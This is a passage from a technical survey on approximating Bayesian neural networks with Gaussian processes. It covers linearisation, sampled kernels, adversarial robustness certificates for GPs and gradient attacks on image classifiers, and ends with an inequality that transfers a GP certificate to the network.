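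The GP is therefore equivalent to a linear model trained on altered targets. Khan and colleagues note that its predictions differ from the network's. To predict the original targets, they add $f(x,w^*) - J(x)w^*$ to the GP's output. This gives a Gaussian with mean $f(x,w^*)$ and variance $J(x)SJ(x)^\top + \sigma^2$, which is the linearised network plus observation noise.

The two-weight network is small enough to check by hand when both weights have standard Gaussian priors and the only training point is $x = 1$, with target 1.1 and noise variance 0.1. The posterior has a peak at $(1, 1)$, where the network's output is 1, and a mirror image at $(-1,-1)$. At the first peak the Jacobian is also $(1, 1)$, so the altered target is $1.1 - 1 + 2 = 2.1$. The linear model $\tilde t = w_1 + w_2 + \text{noise}$ then has posterior mean $(1,1)$, in agreement with the theorem. Each weight has variance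 0.52, and their covariance is $-0.48$. At $x=1$ the linear model predicts 2, with variance 0.095. Adding $f - Jw^* = -1$ to this prediction gives 1, which matches the network's output.

With weights drawn from that same Gaussian, the original network has an average output of 0.52, although it was trained towards 1.1. The standard deviation of its output is 0.77, compared with 0.31 for the linearised network. The output is negative in about 17% of draws, compared with 0.06% for the linearised network.

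This happens because the training point determines only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ in the linear model, and leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ as uncertain as it was under the prior. The difference doesn't affect the linear model's output at this input, but it has a large effect on the network's. At $(2, 0)$, the linearised output is still 1, while the network's is 0. The exact posterior follows a curved ridge of weight pairs that fit the data, but the Gaussian extends in a straight line and leaves the ridge where it bends. Restoring the term that GGN drops would halve the variance of the difference, but the network's average output would still be only 0.78.

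Khan and colleagues' second theorem covers a variational algorithm that also uses the GGN approximation. Each update gives a Gaussian equal to the posterior of a linear model, but the model's features, targets and prior change at every update. Neither theorem bounds the distance between the GP and the network. Adams and colleagues cite this work for GP approximations without guarantees of correctness.

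### Predicting with the linearised network

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, argue that users should make predictions with the linearised network instead of the original. The sum that GGN removes from $H$ is zero if the output is linear in the weights. It is also zero if the network fits every training point perfectly, but that is unrealistic and would suggest overfitting. On their reading, anyone who uses GGN has therefore already replaced the network with its linearisation. Putting weights sampled from the resulting posterior into the original network combines the posterior of one model with the outputs of another.

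They illustrate this with the function $5\tanh(wx + b)$, fitted to points with one class on the left and the other on the right. A long sampling run showed that the exact posterior contains only positive slopes $w$, but the Laplace–GGN Gaussian is symmetric and extends to negative slopes. When a draw has a negative slope, the original function falls from left to right and gets the classes backwards. The linearised function continues the behaviour near $w^*$ and gives a sensible curve for the same draw.

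The effect was much larger on images. Immer and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Predictions from | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network with fixed weights | 91.39% | 80.92% | 0.066 |
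| Network with sampled weights | 84.42% | 21.74% | 0.095 |
| Network with weights from a narrowed Gaussian | 91.20% | 80.78% | 0.052 |
| Linearised network | 92.25% | 81.37% | 0.084 |
| GP using 3,200 training images | 91.36% | 81.01% | 0.017 |

Sampling weights for the original network reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 81% to 22%, where guessing would give 10%. The linearised network was slightly more accurate than the trained network with fixed weights, but less well calibrated. The GP form of the same linearisation, shown in the last row, was better calibrated. Immer and colleagues think this is because it implicitly uses a full covariance matrix, whereas the versions that sample weights had to compress theirs.

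The linearised network did not always beat the trained network with fixed weights. On a small dataset of digits, the average negative log-likelihood (a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes) was 0.250 for the linearised network, 0.094 for the network with fixed weights and 0.875 for the sampled network.

These results are a good reason to deploy the linearised network. The deployed model is then itself a GP, so a certificate for that GP applies to it directly. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that, for a classifier, only the scores before the final conversion into probabilities are Gaussian. A classifier's certificate would therefore have to apply to those scores.

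The same results are a warning for anyone who deploys the original network with sampled weights. The GP was right on 81% of images and the sampled network on 22%, so they disagreed on at least 59% of them. The GP therefore described the network poorly, even though it was a much better classifier. The width of $q$ seems to have caused the gap, since sampled networks worked well again in the row with the narrowed Gaussian, where the weights varied less.

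### How wrong can the linearisation be?

A network with a single weight isolates the error from the effects of training and of compressing the covariance. Let the output be $\tanh(wx)$, so that $f = \tanh(2w)$ at $x = 2$, and let $w$ be Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At $w = 1$ the output is 0.964 and its slope with respect to $w$ is 0.141. Linearising around $w = 1$ therefore gives a Gaussian output with mean 0.964 and standard deviation $0.141 \times 0.5 = 0.071$.

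The network's output is negative whenever $w$ is negative, which happens with probability 2.3% because zero is two standard deviations below the mean of $w$. For the linearised output, zero is 13.6 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a negative output is below $10^{-40}$. A certificate that relied on the linearised network to rule out a sign change would be wrong for about one in 44 draws of $w$.

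The tanh output is nearly flat at $w = 1$ and steep near $w = 0$, where its slope is 2, but the linearisation uses the small slope at $w = 1$ everywhere. It also gives 31% probability to outputs above 1, which tanh cannot produce. The network's true mean is 0.865 and its standard deviation is 0.252, more than three times the linearised value. Since both outputs increase with $w$, the optimal transport plan between their distributions pairs outputs that come from the same $w$, which gives a $W_2$ distance of about 0.23.

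Part of the error is in the mean. The next term of the Taylor expansion would shift the mean by $\tfrac12 f''(1) \times 0.5^2 \approx -0.07$, which is most of the true shift of $-0.10$. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) gives the general rate for a Gaussian variable passed through a smooth function. If the variable's standard deviation is proportional to $\epsilon$, the linearised mean generally has an error of order $\epsilon^2$. If the standard deviation of $w$ were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the missing shift would be a hundred times smaller, about 0.0007, while the output's standard deviation would be only ten times smaller, about 0.007. The linearisation therefore improves as the weights become more certain. But the $\epsilon^2$ rate is not yet an error bound, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the network's second derivatives.

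The constant also varies with the input. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the linear approximation can be poor far from the training data and where the network is highly nonlinear. An input region $T$ may well include such points, because adversarial perturbations produce inputs unlike the training data.

Linearising a network can introduce error even when its units are piecewise linear. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) uses networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small constant where ReLU sets them to zero, and linearises them in both the input and the weights. The linearisation is exact for a perturbation of the input as long as no unit switches between its two slopes, but even then it is generally inexact for a perturbation of the weights, because the output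 contains products of weights from different layers. Linearising the two-weight network dropped the term $0.01\,ab$ even though that network has no nonlinear units.

If only the last layer is random, however, the error disappears. The output before any final nonlinearity is then a fixed set of hidden values $h(x)$ multiplied by Gaussian weights. This is linear in the weights, so under $q$ the BNN is exactly a GP with kernel $h(x)^\top S\, h(x')$. Last-layer Laplace methods are of this type. But they treat every earlier layer as known, so their predictive distributions can leave out much of the uncertainty in a full posterior.

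### Fitting a GP to sampled outputs

One can also avoid derivatives and describe the network by what it does. Draw $M$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from $q$, evaluate the network for each, and use the averages as the mean and kernel:

$$\hat m(x) = \frac1M \sum_{s=1}^M f(x, w_s), \qquad \hat k(x,x') = \frac1M\sum_{s=1}^M \big(f(x,w_s)-\hat m(x)\big)\big(f(x',w_s)-\hat m(x')\big).$$

This only requires running the network, so it works for any distribution over the weights, Gaussian or not. *Variational Implicit Processes* (2018) calls such a random function an implicit process, meaning that one can sample it but its probability density has no usable formula. Its examples include BNNs and data simulators. A recent successor by Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, builds a surrogate prior from sampled functions. The prior's mean and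 covariance converge to those of the original process as the number of samples goes to infinity. The method's posterior corrects the sampled functions themselves, so it can keep some of the structure that a plain GP would lose.

Estimating the kernel from finitely many samples adds further error. If the output is Gaussian, a variance estimated from 100 draws is typically off by about 14%, and heavier tails increase the error. For the untrained two-weight network at $x = 1$, whose output has an average fourth power of 9, the typical error with 100 draws is about 28%. Every function drawn from the fitted GP is the mean plus a weighted combination of the same $M$ sampled functions, so if an input perturbation leaves all of them unchanged, the GP assigns zero variance to the resulting change in output.

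Unlimited samples would fix both problems, but the output distribution would still have the wrong shape. In the tanh example, a Gaussian with the network's exact mean and standard deviation, 0.865 and 0.252, puts 0.03% of its probability below zero. That is far closer to the true probability than $10^{-40}$, but still about 75 times too small. The Gaussian also puts 30% of its probability above 1.

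Whether to linearise or sample therefore depends on the purpose. For the two-weight network trained on one point, a GP fitted to samples has mean 0.52 and standard deviation 0.77 at $x=1$, the same as the network under $q$, while the linearised GP has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.31. The linearised GP predicts the target of 1.1 better, but a certificate for a system that samples its weights needs the fitted GP, because it describes the sampled network better.

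### Learning a kernel from the behaviour of trained networks

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box, in the way that engineers fit a simple model to an expensive simulation. They don't need a distribution over the weights. They train many networks that share an architecture and a training procedure but start from different random weights, often on several related datasets, and record the predictions at held-out inputs. They then choose a family of kernels with a few adjustable parameters $\theta$ and find the values that make the recorded predictions most probable:

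$$\max_\theta \prod_{r,s} P_\theta\big(\text{predictions of network } r \text{ on dataset } s\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability density under a GP with that kernel. One of their two kernel families is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the other has a separate length scale for each input dimension, which measures how far the input must move before the output changes much.

The fitted GP describes a population of networks. Its variance comes from differences between training runs and datasets, so it is not the posterior of any one BNN. Using a single kernel for the whole population makes the kernel easy to interpret but limits how closely the GP can match any one network.

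In their first test, Li and colleagues fitted the wave kernel to groups of 50 untrained networks with 16 or 32 hidden layers. The GP reproduced the periodic behaviour of networks with sine units, including the faster variation of the deeper ones. It captured the general rise and fall of ReLU networks but missed the sharp corner between them, because no setting of this kernel gives functions with corners. Even the best $\theta$ can therefore give a poor match if the kernel family is unsuitable.

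Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether the GP can predict how a network would change if its training data changed. They trained ten networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left and slowly on the right. They then removed training points one at a time, retrained the networks, and compared the results with the GP's leave-one-out predictions, which need no retraining. The predictions were consistent with the retrained networks for the most influential points, and removing the points that the GP ranked as influential tended to change the networks most. At the left edge of the data, the GP overestimated the effect, a known weakness of leave-one-out predictions at boundaries.

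Li and colleagues ran these experiments only on regression with feed-forward networks, and they used a single best value of $\theta$, which leaves out uncertainty about the kernel. In later tests on tabular data, their length-scale kernel seemed to fit tanh networks less well than others. Someone certifying a tanh network through such a surrogate would have to try several kernels. The probability of the recorded predictions under each kernel would show which one fits best, but not how far that GP is from the network.

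## What does a robustness certificate computed on the Gaussian process prove?

Once a network has a GP surrogate, one can try to prove that small changes to the input leave the GP's output nearly unchanged. Cardelli and colleagues derived a certificate for a function drawn at random from the GP's posterior. It gives an upper bound on $\phi$, the probability that somewhere in $T$ the function falls more than $\delta$ below its value at the test point $x^*$. The proof holds for a GP with a given kernel and training data. It does not require the prediction at $x^*$ to be correct, and it does not involve the network.

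### From single points to a region

In the earlier example of ten points, each safe with probability 0.85, the probability that all ten are safe depends on how their values are correlated. It is 0.197 if they are independent, but it can range from zero, if at least one point fails in every draw, to 0.85, if all ten are safe in the same draws. The GP's kernel gives the correlations, but $T$ contains infinitely many points, and the exact distribution of a GP's maximum over a region is known only for a few special cases.

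An alternative is to estimate $\phi$ by sampling. For a GP with two inputs, Cardelli and colleagues drew 10,000 functions, evaluated each at 2,025 grid points around the test point, and counted failures. Apart from sampling noise, the grid can only lead to an underestimate of $\phi$, because a function may dip between grid points. This method is also infeasible for images, since a grid with ten values per pixel has $10^{25}$ points for a patch of 25 pixels.

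### Bounding the largest drop

Write $g(x) = z(x^*) - z(x)$ for the drop from $x^*$ to $x$ after conditioning on the data. This is a difference of jointly Gaussian values, so $g$ is also a GP. Let $M$ be the largest mean drop anywhere in $T$, and let $\hat g$ be $g$ with its mean subtracted. If $g$ exceeds $\delta$ at some point, $\hat g$ must exceed $\delta - M$ there, so

$$\phi \le P\Big(\sup_{x\in T}\hat g(x) > \delta - M\Big).$$

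The remaining problem is the maximum of a zero-mean GP, for which probability theory has two standard tools. The Borell–TIS inequality limits how far the maximum strays above its own average:

$$P\Big(\sup_{x\in T}\hat g(x) > c\Big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{(c-E)^2}{2\xi}\Big) \quad \text{for } c > E.$$

Here $E$ is the maximum averaged over random draws, and $\xi$ is the largest variance of $\hat g$ at any point of $T$. Above $E$, the probability falls off like the tail of one Gaussian with variance $\xi$, however many points $T$ contains.

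Dudley's entropy integral then bounds $E$. It measures the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of $z(x_1) - z(x_2)$, so inputs at which the function nearly always moves together count as close. Let $N(r)$ be the number of balls of radius $r$, in this distance, that it takes to cover $T$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between two points of $T$. Then

$$E \le 12\int_0^{\Delta/2}\sqrt{\ln N(r)}\;dr.$$

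The logarithm appears because the maximum of many Gaussians grows slowly with their number. The average maximum of ten independent standard Gaussians is about 1.5, and for a thousand it is about 3.2. Dudley's integral extends this to infinitely many inputs by counting the balls needed to cover the inputs instead of the inputs themselves.

For a cube $T$ with side $L$ in $d$ input dimensions, the covering number has a simple bound. Suppose that the distance between two inputs is at most $C$ times their ordinary Euclidean distance. Then $N(r) \le (1 + \sqrt d\,C L/r)^d$, and putting the pieces together gives Theorem 1 of Cardelli and colleagues:

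$$\phi \le e^{-\eta^2/(2\xi)}, \qquad \eta = \delta - M - 12\int_0^{\Delta/2}\sqrt{d\,\ln\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt d\,C L}{r}\Big)}\;dr,$$

provided that $\eta$ is positive. So $\delta$ has to exceed the largest mean drop plus the bound on the average random maximum, and whatever is left over determines how small the probability is.

A second theorem covers a classifier's whole output vector. If the absolute changes in $n$ outputs add up to more than $\delta$, at least one output must have changed by more than $\delta/n$. For each output, the theorem bounds the probability of an increase larger than $\delta/n$ and the probability of a decrease larger than $\delta/n$, then adds all the bounds. With ten digit classes, the threshold for each output is only $\delta/10$.

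### How loose is the bound?

A random line $z(x) = bx$, where $b$ is a standard Gaussian, is a GP simple enough to check. For $x^* = 0$ and $T = [-0.1, 0.1]$, with no data, the largest drop from $z(x^*)$ within $T$ is exactly $0.1|b|$, which averages 0.08 and exceeds 0.26 in 1% of draws.

In the theorem, $M = 0$, $d = 1$, $C = 1$, $L = \Delta = 0.2$ and $\xi = 0.01$. The integral term is 1.62, about twenty times the true average. The theorem therefore gives no certificate for $\delta$ below 1.62, and guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% only once $\delta$ reaches 1.93. That certificate is valid, but its tolerance is more than seven times as large as necessary.

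Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight, and their comparison with sampling was more favorable than this toy example. They compared two test points in the two-input problem. The bound was closer to the sampled estimate at the point where the mean was nearly flat and the variance small than at the point where the mean changed quickly and the variance was high. They expect the bound to loosen in general as the variance grows.

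The integral also contains a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of perturbed inputs. This factor is 5 for a patch of 25 pixels and 28 for a full 28-by-28 image, so the integral is larger for the full image even if the other constants stay the same.

The appendix mistakenly bounds $\Delta$ by $2\xi$. Since $\xi$ is a variance and $\Delta$ a standard deviation, the bound should be $2\sqrt\xi$. In the straight-line example, $2\xi$ is 0.02 but the true $\Delta$ is 0.2, so a program that implemented the theorem with the printed formula could issue false certificates.

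### Getting the constants from the kernel

The theorem requires upper bounds on $M$, $\xi$, $\Delta$ and $C$ that hold over all of $T$, which testing many points would not provide. Cardelli and colleagues bound the kernel above and below with straight lines, then propagate those bounds through the GP formulas.

The first step is to write the kernel as a smooth function of one simple quantity. This is the squared distance $u = (x-x')^2$ for the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and the dot product for the ReLU kernel on inputs scaled to length 1. Over $T$, the quantity stays within a known interval, where the function lies between two straight lines. For a convex function such as $e^{-u/2}$, a tangent lies below it and the chord between the endpoints lies above it. If the function is convex in some places and concave in others, the method splits it at the inflection points and combines the bounds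 on the pieces.

With zero prior mean, the GP's posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, $\bar\mu(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that do not depend on $x$. Replacing each kernel value with its lower line where $\alpha_i$ is positive and its upper line where $\alpha_i$ is negative gives a lower bound on the mean. This bound is a quadratic or linear function of $x$, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute exactly.

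For example, the GP with one training point at $x = 0$, target 1 and noise variance 0.1 has posterior mean $e^{-x^2/2}/1.1$, which is 0.551 at $x^* = 1$. Over $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, $u = x^2$ runs from 0.81 to 1.21. The tangent at the midpoint of this range of $u$ gives a lower bound of 0.494 on the mean, so the mean falls at most 0.058 below its value at $x^*$. The true largest drop is 0.055. Cutting $T$ in half and bounding each piece separately lowers the bound on the drop to 0.056 and reduces its error to roughly a quarter of the original.

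The variance is harder to bound because it contains products of kernel values. The largest variance of the drop equals a constant minus the minimum of a convex quadratic function of those values. Standard software can find this minimum if each kernel value may lie anywhere between its two lines, instead of exactly on the curve. This also allows combinations of kernel values that no real input produces, but they can only make the variance bound larger, so the certificate stays valid. The prior kernel is enough to bound $C$, since conditioning on data can only reduce the variance of a difference.

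### Handwritten digits

Cardelli and colleagues applied this to GPs with the ReLU kernel, using the regression setup of Lee and colleagues. Test accuracy was 77% with 100 training images and 95% with 2,000. The main model was trained on 1,000 images and used the kernel of a network with two hidden layers, a weight variance of 3.19 and no bias.

To keep the computation manageable, they perturbed only small patches. They used SIFT, a standard image-processing method, to select 14 salient patches, or features, from three randomly chosen test images, with at most five per image. For each feature, $T$ contained all images that differed from the original only within that patch, by at most 0.05 per pixel, or 0.15 in a second round. They computed the upper bound on the probability that the score of the correct class drops by more than $\delta$.

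Most features had similar bounds at a perturbation size of 0.05. At 0.15, some bounds nearly doubled while others hardly changed, and the features ranked differently. A feature that looks safer than another under weak perturbations may therefore look less safe under stronger ones. A feature's SIFT prominence had no clear relation to its robustness, so a defender could not simply concentrate on the most prominent patches.

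These certificates do not cover an attacker who changes pixels in two patches at once, because the resulting images lie outside $T$. They limit how far the correct class's score can drop, but the label can still be wrong if another class's score rises. Three images are also too few to estimate how often an image would pass.

Cardelli and colleagues separately tested a popular defence, which rejects any input whose predictive variance is high. For one feature per image, they bounded the highest variance in $T$ relative to the variance at the original image. This ratio rose with the number of training images, which would make perturbed images easier to detect. But it fell quickly as they added layers to the kernel, then levelled off. This may be because deeper ReLU kernels distinguish less between inputs.

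Cardelli and colleagues describe the analysis as "exact for GPs, but only approximate for fully-connected NNs". "Exact" means that the inequality holds for the GP without further approximation, although $\phi$ may be far below its bound. They cite weak convergence for the networks, but their study includes no finite network to compare with the certificates.

### Certifying the decision instead of a random function

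Many GP systems report the posterior mean, or the class with the highest averaged probability, without ever drawing a random function. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) certify that decision directly. Their guarantee is the GP counterpart of decision robustness for a BNN, whereas $\phi$, like probabilistic robustness, concerns individual draws.

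In regression, the decision is the posterior mean, so the certificate only has to limit how much $\bar\mu$ changes over $T$. In the one-point example, the lines bound the change in the mean by 0.058. Functions drawn from the same posterior vary much more. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$, they drop by 0.055 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so nearly half of them drop by more than 0.058. The certificate is therefore valid for a system that reports the mean, but not for one that reports a random draw.

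In classification, the GP produces a latent score, which a sigmoid function turns into a class probability. The system averages this probability over the posterior of the score. With two classes and the Gaussian cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ as the sigmoid, the average has a closed form:

$$\pi(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\lambda^{-2} + \bar\Sigma(x)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the steepness of the sigmoid. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that over $T$ the mean is at least 0.8 and the variance between 0.5 and 1. The worst case combines the lowest mean with the highest variance, which gives $\pi \ge \Phi(0.8/\sqrt2) \approx 0.71$. This is above one half, so no input in $T$ changes the class. The formula also shows that the sign of the mean alone determines the class. In a two-class problem, the variance affects the confidence but never the decision.

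If the first bounds are inconclusive, a branch-and-bound algorithm tightens them:

1. Compute a lower bound on $\pi$ over the current box, using the bounds on mean and variance.
2. Evaluate $\pi$ at a point in the box. The true minimum cannot be higher than this value.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, cut the box in two along one input dimension and put both halves on a list.
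4. Continue with the box that has the lowest bound, until the overall gap is at most $\epsilon$.

The lines fit the kernel better on smaller boxes, and Patanè and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any tolerance above zero in finitely many steps. The bounds are also valid if the user stops early. This improves on Theorem 1, whose looseness can't be removed by more computation, although the two methods bound different quantities.

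The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of perturbed inputs. Splitting the range of each of 10 pixels once gives 1,024 boxes, and doing the same for all 196 pixels of a 14-by-14 image gives about $10^{59}$. With more than two classes, the time also grows exponentially with the number of classes. Regression is much faster because it needs no variance bounds.

Patanè and colleagues tested two-class GPs on synthetic points, spam emails, handwritten 3s and 8s, and pictures of shirts and T-shirts, with test accuracies between about 90% and 98%. They again perturbed only selected features of the images. For one test point from each dataset, they gradually enlarged $T$ and compared the certified range with the result of a gradient-based attack, which follows the slope of the GP's output. The certified bounds showed that an adversarial perturbation existed in all four cases.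 The attack missed it on the synthetic point and the digit, and underestimated the worst case on the clothing image. At the synthetic point, following the slope led away from the decision boundary, so a larger step would not have helped.

They also measured how much $\pi$ could vary within $T$ at 50 test points per dataset. With class labels, the GP's exact posterior is not Gaussian, so they compared two Gaussian approximations to it. On the synthetic points and the digits, expectation propagation, which fits the mean and variance more globally, gave models about five times as robust as those from the Laplace method. The difference was smallest on the spam data. A certificate for a GP classifier therefore applies only to the approximation used, and changing the approximation can change the robustness a great deal even when the kernel family and the data stay the same.

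All of these experiments used squared-exponential kernels, which are not the limit of the ReLU networks that Cardelli and colleagues had in mind. The experiments show that one can certify a GP's decisions accurately on small problems, but none compares the GP with a network.

### Random networks before training

Some robustness arguments use the infinite-width limit without computing a certificate for any one input. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) found that for classifiers with random weights in this limit, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary scales as the length of the input divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

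A linear classifier shows where the square root comes from. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x/\sqrt d$ with independent standard Gaussian weights, and let the sign of $f$ be the class. The output is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ in size, and the gradient, $w/\sqrt d$, has length close to 1 when $d$ is large, so the boundary is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ from $x$. This distance is about 4% of $\|x\|$ for an image with 784 pixels and about 0.3% for a colour photograph with 150,528 values.

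The theorem gives a typical scale for robustness and explains why that scale shrinks in high dimensions. It applies to the GP prior, and so to very wide untrained networks. Training changes the function, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular trained classifier.

### Gradient attacks on the posterior

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, do condition on data. They consider attacks that follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over the posterior. They prove that if the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, then for a broad class of kernels, the expected gradient of the GP posterior at any point in that subspace has no component perpendicular to it.

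Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every image. An ordinary network learns nothing about this pixel, so the weights attached to it keep their random starting values, and an attacker can exploit them by brightening the pixel. In a BNN, the data are equally uninformative about those weights, so their posterior equals their prior, which is symmetric around zero. For every network whose output rises when the pixel brightens, there is an equally probable one whose output falls, so the average slope is zero.

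Bortolussi and colleagues extend the GP theorem to BNNs by letting the width go to infinity. This step assumes that taking the gradient is a bounded operation, which does not follow from convergence at finitely many inputs. But when the first-layer weights are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance, the corner-pixel argument holds for the exact posterior at any width and, by rotation, for any linear subspace.

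They also checked the effect on a problem with two inputs whose data lay on the line $x_1 = x_2$. With 512 hidden units, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for BNNs sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, depending on the assumed noise. Narrower BNNs generally had larger slopes. The exact average for a BNN should be zero at every width, so the remaining slope is probably due to the finite number of samples.

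A zero average slope at a point is much weaker than a certificate over $T$. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that individual draws still have non-zero slopes, so a zero average doesn't protect a system that predicts with one sampled network. The average prediction can also change further from the point. For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, a step of length $r$ at right angles to the data multiplies the posterior mean by $e^{-r^2/2}$. A step of 0.1 shrinks it by 0.5% and a step of 1 shrinks it by 39%, even though the slope at the starting point is zero.

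Real images do not lie exactly in a linear subspace, and the theorem does not rule out attacks along the subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore attacked finite networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. One attack takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the other takes 15 smaller steps. The table gives the share of test images on which each attack failed, with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel for digits and 0.05 for clothing.

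| Data and training method | Accuracy | One-step attack failed | Multi-step attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Digits, variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Digits, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Clothing, ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| Clothing, variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |

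The BNNs resisted the attacks better, especially with the sampling method, which comes closer to the exact posterior. They were also less accurate on clean images. The sampled BNN's accuracy on clean digit images was seven percentage points lower.

The failed attacks do not prove that the images are safe. Each attack used a gradient averaged over 50 sampled networks, and when the true average is near zero, the sign of this estimate is mostly noise. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no access to gradients, and it too was less effective against BNNs. But this attack estimates the gradient from small differences in the output, so a nearly flat average output hampers it as well. A gradient attack had failed in the same way on the synthetic point and the digit that Patanè and colleagues examined, yet their certified bounds showed that an adversarial perturbation existed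 in each case.

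## What is needed to carry a certificate from the Gaussian process to the network?

A GP certificate like the one Cardelli and colleagues derived bounds the probability that a function drawn from the GP falls too far somewhere in $T$. A BNN user needs the same bound for functions drawn from the network. Several of the same researchers later pointed out this difference. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) wrote that for BNNs the GP method is only approximate, "with an error that cannot be computed". In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) extended the objection to GP approximations of BNN inference in general, because the guarantees hold for the approximation and come with no error bound. In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) also concluded that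 GP techniques do not apply directly to BNNs, whose outputs are generally not Gaussian.

A short argument can still convert a GP certificate into a bound on the network if the distance between the two models is known and small enough.

### The transfer inequality

Let $f$ be the random function that the network computes when its weights follow the distribution in use, and let $g$ be the GP after conditioning on the data. Both are continuous, and $T$ contains the test point $x^*$. A coupling is a way of drawing $f$ and $g$ together that leaves each with its own distribution. For each joint draw, call the largest difference between the two functions over $T$ the gap. The distance $W$ is the smallest root-mean-square gap that any coupling can achieve:

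$$W = \inf\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x\in T}|f(x)-g(x)|^2\Big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This is again the $W_2$ distance, now between distributions over whole functions. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) uses it to compare random networks with their GPs.

Now choose any $\eta > 0$, and suppose that in some joint draw the gap is at most $\eta$. Then $g(x^*)$ is at least $f(x^*) - \eta$, and $g(x')$ is at most $f(x') + \eta$ for every $x'$ in $T$. If $f$ falls by more than $\delta$ between $x^*$ and $x'$, then $g$ must fall by more than $\delta - 2\eta$. The network can therefore fail at tolerance $\delta$ only if the GP fails at $\delta - 2\eta$ or the gap exceeds $\eta$. Writing $\phi_{\text{net}}$ and $\phi_{\text{GP}}$ for the two failure probabilities, we get

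$$\phi_{\text{net}}(\delta) \le \phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta - 2\eta) + P(\text{gap} > \eta).$$

Markov's inequality takes care of the last term. A non-negative random quantity exceeds a level $t$ with probability at most its mean divided by $t$. Under the best coupling, the squared gap has mean $W^2$, and the gap exceeds $\eta$ exactly when its square exceeds $\eta^2$. This gives the transfer inequality:

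$$\phi_{\text{net}}(\delta) \le \phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta - 2\eta) + \Big(\frac{W}{\eta}\Big)^2.$$

The inequality remains true with upper bounds in place of $\phi_{\text{GP}}$ and $W$.

For example, let $\delta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose the GP fails at 0.3 with probability at most 0.01. If $W = 0.02$, the second term is 0.04, so the network fails with probability at most 0.05. If $W = 0.1$, the second term is 1 and the bound is 1.01, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If $W$ is unknown, the GP's bound of 0.01 gives no bound on the network's failure probability.

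The choice of $\eta$ is free, but it matters. A small $\eta$ keeps the GP's threshold close to $\delta$ but makes the second term large, while a large $\eta$ does the opposite. To see the trade-off, suppose that the GP's failure probability at threshold $c$ is at most $e^{-c^2/0.0195}$, which is 0.01 at $c = 0.3$, and keep $W = 0.02$:

| $\eta$ | GP threshold | GP term | Distance term | Bound for the network |
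|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.160 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.018 | 0.15 |

The threshold $\delta - 2\eta$ has to stay above zero, so $\eta$ must be less than $\delta/2$. This puts a lower limit on the failure probability we can certify with a given $W$, however good the GP certificate is. With $\delta = 0.5$, certifying a failure probability of 1% requires $W$ below 0.025, and certifying one in a million requires $W$ below 0.00025.

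Markov's inequality is crude, but we can't improve on it if $W$ is all we know. If a network agrees with the GP in 96% of joint draws and has a gap of 0.1 in the other 4%, then $W$ is at most 0.02, although the gap reaches 0.1 with probability 0.04. We could get a tighter bound if we knew that large gaps were rarer than this. For instance, a fourth-power version of the distance, $W_4$, gives a second term of $(W_4/\eta)^4$, which is 0.0016 for $W_4 = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

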